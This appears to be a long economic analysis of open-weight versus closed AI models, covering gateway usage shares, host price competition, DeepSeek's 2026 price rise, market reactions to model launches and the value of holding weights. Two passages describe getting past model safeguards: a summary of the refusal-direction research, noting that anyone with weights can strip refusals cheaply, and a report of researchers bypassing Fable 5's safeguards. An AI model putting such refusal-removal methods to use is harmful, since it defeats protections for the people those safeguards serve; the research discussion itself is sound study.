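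Closed models have a much larger share of spending than of tokens. Opus 5.5 accounted for 3.5% of the tokens used for writing software and 27% of the spending. On Vercel in June, Anthropic had 32% of the tokens and 61% of the spending, including at least 72% of the spending on coding agents, back-office agents and tools that generate applications, where mistakes are expensive. Vercel's interpretation is that customers send bulk work to cheap models and risky work to the best ones. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the totals whether the same customers do both or different customers prefer different models.

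Customers also still adopt the strongest closed models quickly when they are released. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and within four days customers were sending it 22 requests for every 100 they sent to Opus 4.8. Then the American export-control order took it offline for the rest of the month. Customers therefore mostly couldn't buy the strongest closed model in June, when Vercel recorded a 29% share for open-weight models. The open share nearly doubled again by August, long after Fable 5 had returned, so its absence can't have been the main cause of the rise.

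### Would a cheap closed model do as well?

Cheap closed models offer the best available test of whether customers choose open-weight models for their openness or their price. If price is the reason, an equally capable closed model at the same price should attract them too.

In 2025 several closed models competed with open ones on price. *State of AI* lists an average price of $0.147 per million tokens for Google's closed Gemini 2.0 Flash and $0.394 for the March version of DeepSeek V3, and Gemini got about a third more use. The most successful example was Grok Code Fast 1, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in late August 2025. Demirer and colleagues' chart shows open models' share of OpenRouter tokens rising from about 25% in January to 45% in August, then falling back to 25% by December. They attribute the fall to popular xAI models such as Grok Code Fast 1.

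That chart conflicts with the same paper's summary, which puts the open share consistently below 30%, and with Nagle and Yue's range of 15% to 30% for May to September. The studies may have treated free or unreleased models differently. Differences of about ten points between studies of 2025 therefore don't mean much, but the rise to 78% is far too large to explain this way.

Grok Code Fast 1 doesn't seem to have taken many customers from other models straight away. Total use rose unusually fast when it came out, and Demirer and colleagues found no immediate switching away from the leading models. With total use growing that fast, open models could lose share even if people used them as much as before. At the start of December 2025, another cheap closed model from xAI, Grok 4.1 Fast, was the most used model on OpenRouter, with 652 billion tokens a week, or 12% of the total.

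A year later, cheap open-weight models had taken that position. According to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 1017 processed 326 trillion tokens in the thirty days to 7 December 2026, about ten times as many as OpenAI's low-priced closed model, GPT-6 Luna. Luna processed 32.9 trillion, slightly more than Opus 5.5, so a cheap closed model can still attract heavy use.

The two models differ in price and ability as well as openness, so the tenfold difference isn't the effect of releasing the weights. Some of DeepSeek's price advantage may come from the release, since 50 hosts compete to sell V4.1 Flash 1017. But a customer who picks the model because it costs two cents per million tokens would presumably pick a closed model that did the same work at the same price.

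Meta's experience is better evidence that open weights alone attract few customers on gateways such as OpenRouter. Its Llama models once had a third of all open-weight use there and now have less than 0.1%, according to Zhang. People can still download Llama, but customers left because newer models were better or cheaper. In November, 84% of all tokens on OpenRouter went to models less than three months old.

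Success among open-weight models is also very uneven. DeepSeek had 65% of open-weight tokens in November, or about half of all tokens on the platform. Without DeepSeek, open-weight models would have had about 55% of the remaining tokens. This is still a majority, but the difference between 55% and 78% depended on one company's decisions about price and quality. DeepSeek's position isn't secure, since its share of open-weight tokens had fallen to 17% in March, when MiniMax overtook it. In the week to 7 December, use of V4.1 Flash 1017 fell by 28% while use of Opus 5.5 rose by 46%.

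Of the evidence here, Nagle and Yue's regression comes closest to testing openness by itself, because it compares open and closed models with the same price and test scores. Customers used the open ones less. That was in July 2025, and prejudice against open models, or against Chinese ones, may have weakened since. But open models' large customer gains in 2026 coincided with better open models and a new kind of customer that needed cheap tokens, while the weights had been just as downloadable the year before. Model strength and price therefore probably explain most of the change on gateways, and openness probably contributed mainly by lowering the price.

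### Who is missing from the data

Gateways don't count tokens from companies that run the weights on their own machines for control or privacy, so gateway data understates open-weight use.

The gateways also don't record most use of closed models. People who use ChatGPT, programmers who subscribe to Claude, and large companies that buy directly from OpenAI all bypass OpenRouter. Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handled between 0.3% and about 1% of the market in 2025. Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where most of the widely used models came from OpenAI, processed 100 trillion tokens in the second quarter of 2025, a volume that took OpenRouter about ten months. A 78% share on OpenRouter therefore can't be used to estimate a share of the whole market, let alone of consumer use.

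OpenRouter's customers are also unusual in that many are young companies that build applications, and they chose a service designed to make switching between models easy. Nagle and Yue think such customers are more willing than most to try open models. They argued that users as a whole therefore neglected open models in 2025 even more than their data suggested. By the same reasoning, the reversal of 2026 was probably smaller outside OpenRouter.

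The companies that publish these figures also have a commercial interest in what they show. OpenRouter charges customers a 5.5% fee when they buy credit and has more to offer when good models come from many developers. Vercel sells a competing gateway, and in its index it advises customers to use models from several laboratories. Databricks earns money by hosting open-weight models, and in November it published an article on why companies should use them. A company that sells easy switching is likely to publicise figures that make switching look normal, though this is no reason to think the counts are false.

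Larger businesses appear to be changing more slowly. In June 2026, when open-weight models accounted for 29% of Vercel's tokens, only about one in eight of its enterprise customers ran one in production, even counting models from every host. A few heavy users can evidently raise the token share substantially. Demirer and colleagues also examined company-level records from Azure up to June 2025 and found that in any given month, more than half of the companies used just one model, and most of those that used several sent over 90% of their tokens to one.

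## Does releasing weights change prices and profits?

Customers moved to open-weight models in 2026 mainly because those models had become good and cheap. If they were cheap because anyone could host them, releasing the weights helped cause the move. The best evidence comes from models that many hosts sell at once, and from what happened to rivals' prices and share values when a strong open-weight model appeared.

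### Why competing hosts hold a price down

Suppose a host spends $0.20 on chips, electricity and staff to process a million tokens with an open model, and charges $0.50. Another company can download the same model, charge $0.40 and still make a profit. Others can go lower, until the price barely covers the costs of the hosts that could take over the business. If one host can do the work for $0.10 and every other host needs $0.20, the price can stay just under $0.20, and the more efficient host keeps the difference.

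This works only while hosts have spare chips. When every chip is in use, a host gains nothing by cutting its price, because it couldn't serve the new customers. The price can then rise well above running costs, and the chips' owners get the extra money.

Releasing the weights lets hosts compete to offer a model, but they also have to want to offer it, and many open models have only one host. Demirer and colleagues counted 137 open models with a single host on OpenRouter in the month to 6 December 2025, 32 with two, and only 14 with ten or more. According to OpenRouter, the number of hosts grew from 78 to 131 in the year to November 2026.

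When several companies sell the same model, their prices vary much more if the model is open than if it is closed. Demirer and colleagues measured this spread by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average. It was close to zero for closed models, probably because the developers' contracts with cloud companies fix the price. For open models it reached 1.7 in some cases. Open models' prices also changed more often. Weighted by use, 10.5% of them changed in a typical week, compared with 0.9% for closed models.

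Hosts charge widely different prices for the same model, although competition should push identical goods toward one price. Demirer and colleagues found that faster hosts charged more, but they still thought the spread was surprisingly large. Competition therefore gives a low price to buyers who shop around, while others may pay several times as much.

### DeepSeek's price rise of August 2026

DeepSeek's price rise in August 2026 tested whether a developer can charge more for a model it has already released. Mozilla calls it the first rise in an open model's list price. DeepSeek had charged $0.28 per million output tokens for its smaller model, V4 Flash. Rai (2026), in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*, reported that from 16 August it charged $1.32 at busy times and half that at other times. The output price for the larger V4-Pro rose from $0.87 to $3.96 at busy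 times.

The steepest increase was for cached input, the stored text that a host can reread cheaply. Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026) reports increases of up to 1,100%, which matches the rise in V4-Pro's cached-input price from 0.025 to 0.3 yuan.

Part of the rise reversed an earlier cut. In May, Yicai Global reported in *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent* that V4-Pro's discounted output price was 6 yuan, which implies a launch price of 24 yuan. The new price at busy times was 27 yuan, about 12% above the launch price.

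DeepSeek said the price increase was meant to allocate its resources more reasonably. Yicai Global's *China’s DeepSeek Warns of ‘Significant’ Price Increase After Undercutting US AI Rivals* linked the increase to a shortage of computing power. DeepSeek was also raising money and preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had reason to show investors a better profit margin.

Many other hosts charged no more than the old price. OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026) listed 29 offers from 25 hosts in early November, none of them from DeepSeek. Fourteen offers were at or below DeepSeek's old prices for both new input ($0.14) and output ($0.28), and the median output price was $0.30. Eight hosts copied DeepSeek's new list price, but five of those discounted it by 7% to 90%. A customer with a short question could therefore avoid the increase by changing hosts.

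Agents are a harder case because most of the text they send is cached. The table shows the cost of a million tokens for an agent whose traffic is 90% cached input, 9% new input and 1% output. OpenRouter found that cached and new input together made up 99% of agents' tokens in October, but the split between them is an assumption. DeepSeek's prices for new input are the ones that other hosts copied, halved for off-peak hours.

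| Seller of V4 Flash | New input | Cached input | Output | Agent's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek before 16 August | $0.14 | $0.0028 | $0.28 | $0.018 |
| DeepSeek afterwards, busy times | $0.44 | $0.014 | $1.32 | $0.065 |
| DeepSeek afterwards, quiet times | $0.22 | $0.007 | $0.66 | $0.033 |
| DeepInfra in November | $0.06 | $0.015 | $0.18 | $0.021 |
| Nebius in November | $0.14 | $0.010 | $0.28 | $0.024 |
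| Baseten in November | $0.13 | $0.028 | $0.26 | $0.040 |
| Cohere in November | $0.14 | $0.070 | $0.28 | $0.078 |

Cohere charged DeepSeek's old prices for new input and output, but an agent would have cost more to run through Cohere than through DeepSeek at its new price for busy times. Only two of the 29 offers, from Baidu and StreamLake, would have made this agent cheaper to run than it was at DeepSeek's old price, and both included discounts of 80% or more.

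DeepSeek probably either had lower caching costs than most other hosts or was willing to subsidise caching. Competition from those hosts couldn't keep DeepSeek's price below what they needed to charge, so DeepSeek had some room to raise it. Its new off-peak price was within the range other hosts charged, but its peak price was well above most of theirs.

These prices are from November, after DeepSeek had released a successor, V4.1 Flash. Some hosts may have cut prices because demand for the old model was falling, but DeepInfra seems to have charged the same $0.18 for output in August.

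In late October, average prices still differed by a factor of up to 5.9 across the 16 hosts compared in Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 (Max) API 제공업체 벤치마킹 및 분석* (2026). The fastest host, PrimaLabs, was also the second cheapest, so buyers weren't simply paying more for speed.

Customers of V4 Flash could switch to another host and keep using the same model, while customers of a closed developer that made the same price increase could only switch to a different model. This is the clearest case in the evidence of release itself affecting what people pay, because the model was equally capable at every host.

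### Two launches and two falls in share prices

Share prices reflect how investors expect a new model to affect other companies' profits. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, published in October 2026, the Bank of Italy economist Marco Taboga compares the launch of R1 in January 2025 with that of Kimi K3 in July 2026. Both models came close to the best closed ones, and their Chinese developers published the weights or promised to.

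DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1-preview. DeepSeek reported spending about $5.6 million on computing to train R1's base model and about $294,000 on the later training that taught R1 to reason. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training cost at $79 million. DeepSeek's training figures leave out earlier research and failed attempts, and some analysts doubted them.

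K3 was priced like a leading model, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $5 and $30, and Claude Fable 5 cost $10 and $50. K3 writes long answers, which offset part of its lower price. Its output tokens cost 50% less than Sol's, but running Artificial Analysis' whole set of tests cost only 29% less, at $2,437 against $3,443. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 cost $712 on the same tests.

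| Change in price | R1: 24 to 27 January 2025 | K3: 15 to 17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | No figure | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | No figure | −35.1% |

Taboga reads the first fall as a response to news about the cost of AI. If companies could train and run a leading model so cheaply, they might need far fewer chips than investors had assumed, which was bad for Nvidia. K3 instead showed that another company could supply a model of this quality at roughly the going price, which was worst for companies that sold similar models and had little else to sell. Before K3, Zhipu had the highest-scoring open-weight model.

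This reading is plausible, but the figures can't establish it. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods. In July 2026 investors were also revaluing chip companies generally, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. Taboga doesn't try to separate these causes, and warns that they may have made a launch's effect look smaller or larger than it was.

The contrast between the two columns is also weaker than it looks, because Taboga has no January 2025 figures for Zhipu and MiniMax, which weren't yet publicly traded. If they had been, their shares might have fallen just as sharply after R1, making the two episodes look more alike.

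Investors expected public weights in both cases, so openness can't explain why one launch hurt Nvidia so much more than the other. The difference must come from something else, such as the models' costs, the state of the market or other news. Openness may still have contributed to both falls, but this comparison can't show whether it did.

### Eleven days without the weights

K3's launch allows a more direct test, because Moonshot sold access for eleven days before anyone could download the model. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. It met that deadline (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*).

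Customers and investors reacted strongly to K3 while it was available only as a service. Shares in Zhipu and MiniMax had stopped falling by 17 July, ten days before Moonshot released the weights. Moonshot's share of spending on Vercel's gateway also rose from 0.60% to 5.06% before the weights came out. Within days of K3's launch, demand was so high that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers.

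This supports Amodei's view that a rival's strength is what matters. Customers who used K3 in those eleven days got the same thing as customers of a closed model, and many evidently found it worth paying for.

However, the promised release could have influenced both customers and investors. A company deciding whether to build a product on K3 knew that it could soon choose another host. Investors could work out that Zhipu would soon no longer make the best downloadable model. They had good reason to believe Moonshot's promise because it had published the weights of its earlier Kimi models.

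A little algebra shows why the share prices can't settle the matter. Let S be the effect on Zhipu's shares of a strong new rival, and R the further effect of that rival's weights being public. If investors thought at launch that the weights would come out with probability p, the shares should change by

S + pR at launch, and (1 − p)R when the weights appear.

Suppose p was 0.9 and K3 caused the whole 35.1% fall. Then S could be −35.1% and R zero, which would fit the strength view. But S could also be −17.1% and R −20%, in which case openness accounted for about half of the fall. The release on 27 July would then have moved the shares by only 2%, too little to notice in an ordinary week. A surprise release, or the sudden cancellation of a promised one, would be far more informative.

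K3's price changed very little after the release. Most of the first hosts copied Moonshot's price. Soon afterwards, the cheapest host on OpenRouter charged $2.80 for input and $14 for output, about 7% less than Moonshot. In late August, Mozilla compared list prices and put a leading open model at 30% of the price of Fable 5, the same ratio as at K3's launch price.

The evidence on whether release lowers prices therefore differs between V4 Flash and K3. V4 Flash has about a tenth as many parameters as K3, so more companies can afford to run it. K3's licence also requires large hosts to enter into agreements, and fees under those agreements may keep its price up. Everyone running K3 may also have been short of chips, as Moonshot was. If so, the main early benefit of release may have been that other hosts could serve customers Moonshot had to turn away.

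It is much harder to tell whether the release increased K3's use. According to Taboga, a few days after K3's launch Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook K3 to top the Artificial Analysis index. OpenAI cut some prices on 30 July, and DeepSeek released its improved V4 Flash on 31 July. Any of these could have changed K3's use in the weeks after its weights came out.

### Do closed rivals cut their prices?

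An open-weight model could also save money for people who never use it, if closed developers cut their prices to keep customers. The strongest recent example is OpenAI's 30 July price cut for GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model for bulk work. Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price by 80% three weeks after launching the model. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* gives the new prices as $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output, so the old prices were $1 and $6.

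An 80% cut so soon after a launch suggests that OpenAI had misjudged what rivals would charge. The cut came three days after the release of K3's weights and one day before the release of the new V4 Flash, whose preview version had been on sale since April. But Google also released three closed models in its cheap Flash line that month. OpenAI might have been responding to any of these models, or passing on a fall in its own costs.

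The cut also shows that price comparisons depend on the seller. From 16 August, DeepSeek charged $1.32 for V4 Flash output at busy times, more than the price of Luna, a closed model. Luna faced stronger price competition from the other hosts, many of which still sold V4 Flash output for $0.28 or less.

In China, the price cuts that followed the V4 models were even larger. eWeek's *DeepSeek V4 Pushes China’s AI Rivals to Slash Prices* reports that Xiaomi cut the price of MiMo-V2.5 by up to 99%, and that use of the model then surged. But Taboga lists MiMo as an open-weight model, so this was one open developer responding to another.

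In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) makes the much broader claim that every major open release triggers measurable price cuts by closed competitors. Du collected 62 prices from 2020 to 2026, most of them launch prices, and looked for a date at which the downward trend changed. Du used a Chow test, which checks whether separate trends before and after a given date fit the prices much better than a single trend. The improvement was largest for 1 May 2024. Du concludes that competition replaced technology as the main cause of falling prices around then, and attributes this partly to a price war that DeepSeek started.

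The test is weak evidence for that conclusion. DeepSeek released its open V2 model in May 2024 at $0.14 per million input tokens, but OpenAI released the closed GPT-4o the same month, which cut the price of GPT-4-level ability from $30 to $5. Du names both as causes, and the data can't separate their effects. Only 16 of the prices come from before the break. Du also tried many dates and kept the one with the strongest result, which makes a chance finding more likely than the reported probability of 0.5% suggests. With a threshold adjusted for this search, the result would be borderline.

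More importantly, Du makes the claim about closed competitors in the discussion of competition policy but never tests it. A test would check whether the prices of existing closed models fell by more than usual in the weeks after open releases.

Other evidence from before 2026, however, suggests that open-weight releases had little effect on the prices of closed models. Demirer and colleagues found that closed models mostly kept their launch price for as long as they were on sale, and that their successors often cost the same. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet had nearly identical prices, even though DeepSeek had released R1 shortly before Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out.

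Du's own figures on reasoning models show the same thing. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, and DeepSeek's R1 later offered similar ability for $0.55. Du takes this as proof that o1's price reflected market power, which assumes DeepSeek wasn't selling at a loss. But OpenAI's next large reasoning model, o3, came out a few months later at $10. Less than two weeks after R1, OpenAI did introduce the smaller o3-mini at $1.10, so pressure from R1 may have lowered the prices of its cheaper models while its best one stayed expensive.

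The same division appeared in the summer of 2026. OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%, while Fable 5 still cost $50 per million output tokens when DeepSeek announced its price increase in August. Open-weight models seem to hold down the prices of closed models mainly where they can do the same work, as one would expect from the earlier example of the buyer with a credible alternative.

### Who keeps the profit?

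When a customer buys V4 Flash from Nebius, Nebius spends much of the money on chips and electricity. DeepSeek, which paid to train the model, gets nothing from the sale unless Nebius has agreed to pay it. If competition also keeps Nebius's margin thin, most of the money goes to the companies that make and own the chips.

Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter of 2026, although investors had feared after R1 that cheap models would reduce the demand for chips. Taboga attributes this to the Jevons paradox, in which something gets cheaper and people use so much more of it that their total use of resources rises.

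Price alone probably can't explain that much growth. Demirer and colleagues found that a 1% lower price at a single host went with about 1.1% more use. If the whole market responded as strongly, the 84% fall in OpenRouter's average price during 2026 would have multiplied paid tokens by about 7.5, but customers bought 52 times as many. Most of the growth must have had other causes, such as better models and the spread of agents, which would have raised demand for chips even if every model had been closed.

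Chips are one example of what economists call complementary assets, the things a seller needs besides the model itself. Taboga lists several others:

- the software that feeds the model its instructions, calls it repeatedly and handles its errors, as Claude Code does for programming;
- connections to tools, such as browsers and company databases;
- search systems that supply current information;
- guarantees about reliability, security and the handling of data.

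Publishing the weights doesn't give anyone these assets, so a company that owns them can still have something to charge for even if its model is no longer ahead.

Moonshot, for example, had to pause new subscriptions because it lacked the chips to run K3 for everyone who wanted it, even though it had no rival host to undercut it. A company with a weaker model and more chips could have taken that business.

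A developer survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData also suggests that practical obstacles such as cost and compliance limit the use of open models more than poor model quality does. Open models were 12 percentage points less likely than closed ones to reach production. Of 1,411 developers asked about obstacles to using open models, 27% named the cost of computing, 26% security or legal compliance, and 24% maintenance. Only 17% said the models weren't good enough. Mozilla promotes open AI and has an interest in showing that the models are good enough, but it also published the finding that fewer open models reach production.

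Taboga also cites share prices as evidence. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi publish open-weight models, as Zhipu does, but after K3's launch Alibaba and Tencent fell by little more than 1% and Xiaomi rose. These companies also have shops, phones, cloud services and hundreds of millions of customers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because AI models are such a small part of their business that their shares would have barely moved even if K3 had made those models worthless.

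Complementary assets do not fully protect a developer against open-weight competitors. The American start-up Lindy reportedly moved all of its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. A company like Lindy builds its own software around the model, so it has less need for Anthropic's software. Developers that earn most of their revenue from selling tokens to such customers are more exposed than those that sell finished products.

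Moonshot has attracted investors despite giving away the weights. Around the time of K3's launch, it was reportedly seeking a stock-market valuation of about $30 billion, roughly 100 times its yearly revenue of $300 million. Investors paying that price would be betting that Moonshot can earn far more from its own service, or from licensing the model to other hosts, even though the model is available elsewhere.

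### The precedent of open-source software

Companies that sold software faced a similar threat in the 1990s, when programmers were giving away operating systems, web servers and databases that did much of what the paid products did. Many sellers expected their profits to disappear. Free and paid software both still make money, and Taboga gives four reasons why.

Free software appealed most to organisations that had their own engineers and wanted to inspect and change it. Others preferred a finished product with support. Sellers of closed software also moved into related services, such as hosting, security and consulting. Cheap components made it easier to build products, which increased demand for whatever else those products needed. For instance, free web server software helped create the commercial internet, whose businesses then bought databases and computing power.

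Finally, some of the threatened companies began to profit from free software. Microsoft, once openly hostile to the free operating system Linux, later supported it on its Azure cloud. Amazon built cloud services around free database programs that it didn't own. A cloud provider gains when software becomes cheap, because customers then have more to spend on renting its computers.

Something similar is happening with AI. Amazon and Microsoft host open-weight models. Nvidia publishes its own, which encourages people to buy its chips. In August 2026 the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter, which earns a fee on customers' spending whichever model they choose.

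Taboga adds two cautions. First, volunteers wrote much of the early free software, whereas capable open-weight models come from companies that spend heavily on training and can stop releasing weights when it no longer suits them. Second, the software industry's survival did not help the companies that could no longer charge for their main product.

AI models also cost more to run than ordinary software. A company can give a program to a million more people at almost no cost, and they run it on computers they already have, but K3 needs time on expensive chips every time someone uses it. Free software could therefore push the price of some programs to zero, while free weights can lower the price of using a model only to the cost of running it. Because chips are scarce, more of what customers pay will go to the chips' owners than in the 1990s.

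## What do people gain from holding the weights themselves?

A closed developer can match an open-weight model's price, but it can't give customers control of their own copy without handing over the weights. People with a copy can change the model, run it in private, study its internals, and keep using it after the developer or a government wants them to stop. Closed developers sell partial substitutes for some of these freedoms, and people who use an open-weight model through a hosting company get only some of them. Running a copy also costs money, and many users depend on the companies, mostly Chinese, that train the best open-weight models.

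### Building on another company's model

People publish modified models in very large numbers. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen had over 100,000 derivatives in March 2026, the most of any model family on Hugging Face. Luong works for a commission that advises the US Congress on China. A derivative can be a serious product or a compressed copy made in an afternoon, so this number is a poor measure of how many people use these models.

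Airbnb told congressional investigators that it runs customised Qwen models for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). A fine-tuned model also summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. But Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, gave a simpler reason for favouring Qwen over ChatGPT, telling reporters that it was "fast and cheap", according to The Wire China's *Cheap and Open Source Chinese AI Models Are Taking Off* (2025). A closed model at the same price, with fine-tuning included, might have served Airbnb just as well.

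Openness mattered more to Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. In early 2026 it released its own model, Composer 2, which it said performed about as well as OpenAI's and Anthropic's top models at a fraction of the cost. Anysphere later disclosed that it had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi, according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*.

Anysphere offers closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI in Cursor, but both companies also sell programming tools that compete with it. If Anysphere had fine-tuned one of their models through an API, a competitor would have limited the training, kept the resulting weights and been able to cut off access to them. With Kimi's weights, Anysphere could train as much as it could afford and sell the result as its own product. If Kimi had been just as strong but closed, Anysphere would have needed a special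 deal with Moonshot to build Composer 2 on it.

Very few people at Airbnb or Cursor handle weights. Airbnb's guests and the programmers who use Cursor benefit from the adapted models without having a copy, and Airbnb runs its models on an American service provider's infrastructure.

### Private and offline use

A bank that runs its own model decides how long to keep the data, whereas a company that sends text to a closed model has to rely on the developer's promises about its handling, which the developer can change. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get around the model's safeguards. Anthropic conceded in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this "carries real costs for us with customers". *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*,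 a DeepLearning.AI article, argues that the change made developers wonder whether they could safely build on any single closed provider.

However, a closed service can be easier for a regulated company than a private copy. Mozilla points out that closed services usually come with security audits, terms that meet American health-privacy law, and an option to store no data. A hospital that runs its own model has to secure the system and document its compliance itself. This may help explain why security, privacy and compliance ranked almost as high as computing costs among the obstacles in Mozilla's survey, even though privacy is a common reason for wanting an open model.

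Small models that work offline benefit their users directly. In East Africa, farmers can point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the whole model is on the phone. A closed developer could also put a model on phones, but only if it expected to profit. Mozilla's other example is a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market. The broadcaster's licence keeps the recordings with the communities that supplied them.

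### Research inside the model

Some experiments require researchers to read and change the activations inside a model. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied how models decline harmful requests. They gave each model harmful and harmless instructions, averaged its activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in the space of possible activations.

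Removing that direction from the model's activations mostly stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. The researchers saw this in 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, including several versions of Qwen and Llama.

An ordinary API doesn't allow this experiment. Anthropic's staff could run it on Claude without releasing the weights, but outsiders need the weights to discover and check such findings themselves. Few researchers do this work, and everyone else benefits through what they publish, which can improve closed models too. Anyone with the weights can also use the same finding to remove a model's refusals with little compute.

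### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. Anthropic cut off everyone's access to the models because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time.

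Willison (2026) was running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model answered at 6:57 p.m. Pacific time, less than five hours after the order arrived. The next attempt produced an error message that recommended an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. Anthropic tested other models and found that many weaker ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. The government had therefore shut down a service over an ability that people could still get from other models.

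The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day under the same name but with a new filter that changed the service somewhat. The filter blocks the technique from Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also stops harmless requests more often during routine programming and passes them to Opus 4.8.

An open-weight model would have protected users from both the interruption and the change, as the security researcher Niels Provos argued in an essay three days after the suspension. According to Noqta's (2026) summary of the essay, people who run open weights can stay on one exact version of a model, keep full records of its reasoning for audits, and ignore a political order to revoke it.

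The protection is weaker for people who run the model through a hosting company. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights, the government could still have ordered American hosts to stop selling it, and those hosts' customers would have needed one in another country. Most of Anthropic's customers could fall back on Opus 4.8, so for nineteen days they lost only Fable 5's advantages over it.

A saved copy also loses value as better models appear. OpenRouter's customers quickly move to newer models, so most evidently don't want to keep the same one for years. A copy mainly gives them time to switch models without an interruption.

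### A country's own model

The suspension worried governments as well as companies. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Britain is assessing the damage it would suffer if it lost access to the best American models. The Fable 5 order was one reason for the review. The government's response to this risk includes a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware and a £500 million fund for domestic AI.

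Switzerland has gone further by training its own model, Apertus, on public supercomputers and publishing the weights, data and code. A hospital in Switzerland or Kenya can run Apertus on its own machines, and no foreign government can switch the model off. Schneier (2026) notes in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that Spain and Singapore also run public AI laboratories.

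But Switzerland's independence comes mainly from having trained Apertus itself. The Swiss government would have been nearly as independent if the universities had kept the weights private and offered the model as a national service. Publishing the weights extends that independence to people outside the universities, who can keep using the model even if the project loses its funding.

The Swiss also give up some performance for independence, since Apertus isn't among the most capable models. A Swiss company that needs better results still has to rent a foreign model or download one. A country without its own laboratory can get a strong model that nobody can take back only by downloading one, and it will still depend on foreign developers for the next version.

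### What it costs to run a copy

How much of each benefit people get depends on whether they run the model themselves.

| Benefit | Someone running their own copy | Someone using a host |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | Can make any change and keep the result | Can make the changes the host offers |
| Privacy | Keeps all text on their own machines | Sends text to the host and relies on a contract |
| Research | Can record and alter activations | Usually sees only the text |
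| Continuity | Can use the model as long as the hardware works | Can move to another host, if one still offers the model |

Nobody can count exactly how many organisations run their own copy of a model and how many use one through a host, because anyone can download a model without becoming its developer's customer. In Mozilla's survey, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. Those figures combine self-hosting with use through hosts. For models as large as Kimi K3, hosts' customers must greatly outnumber organisations with their own copy.

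People who run a model privately on a modest machine also have to accept a weaker model. Mozilla found that the best model for a single server scored ten points below the leading closed model on the index it used, and the best for a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. The best open model of any size was only three points behind.

Hosts can usually run a model more cheaply than a single customer can, because they share their chips among many customers. Suppose a company rents a server for $30 an hour, or $21,900 for a 730-hour month, and a host offers the same model at an average of $0.30 per million tokens. The company would have to process 73 billion tokens a month, or about 28,000 a second day and night, before the server became cheaper than the host. If the staff use it only in office hours, the server is idle most of the time but costs the same. The company would also need engineers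 to maintain it.

Computing costs were the most common obstacle in Mozilla's survey, but 23% of developers also cited difficulty deploying, hosting or scaling a model, and 22% cited a lack of specialised support. Only 12% reported no major challenge.

Developers may abandon open models because they are hard to operate rather than because of money, though. Those who had given up on open models were more likely than those still using them to complain about operating the models, but no more likely to complain about cost or compliance. Larger companies got closed models into production more reliably than small companies did, but had no such advantage with open ones. Mozilla concludes that developers lack good tools rather than money. Mozilla builds open tools and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the comparison by company size supports it.

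### Does release spread power?

If most people use open models on someone else's computers, releasing the weights may simply move power from model developers to chip owners. Dario Amodei made this argument in a post on 15 August 2026. He wrote that AI is "*structurally* a technology that tends to concentrate power". The reason is the scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve as developers use more computation to train them. The best models therefore come from whoever can pay for the most chips.

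Amodei agreed that open weights "help some", but said they shift the concentration towards those with the most computing power, "roughly the frontier labs plus maybe hardware providers". To address this, Amodei prefers impartial rules that restrain the leading companies but still leave room for open-weight models.

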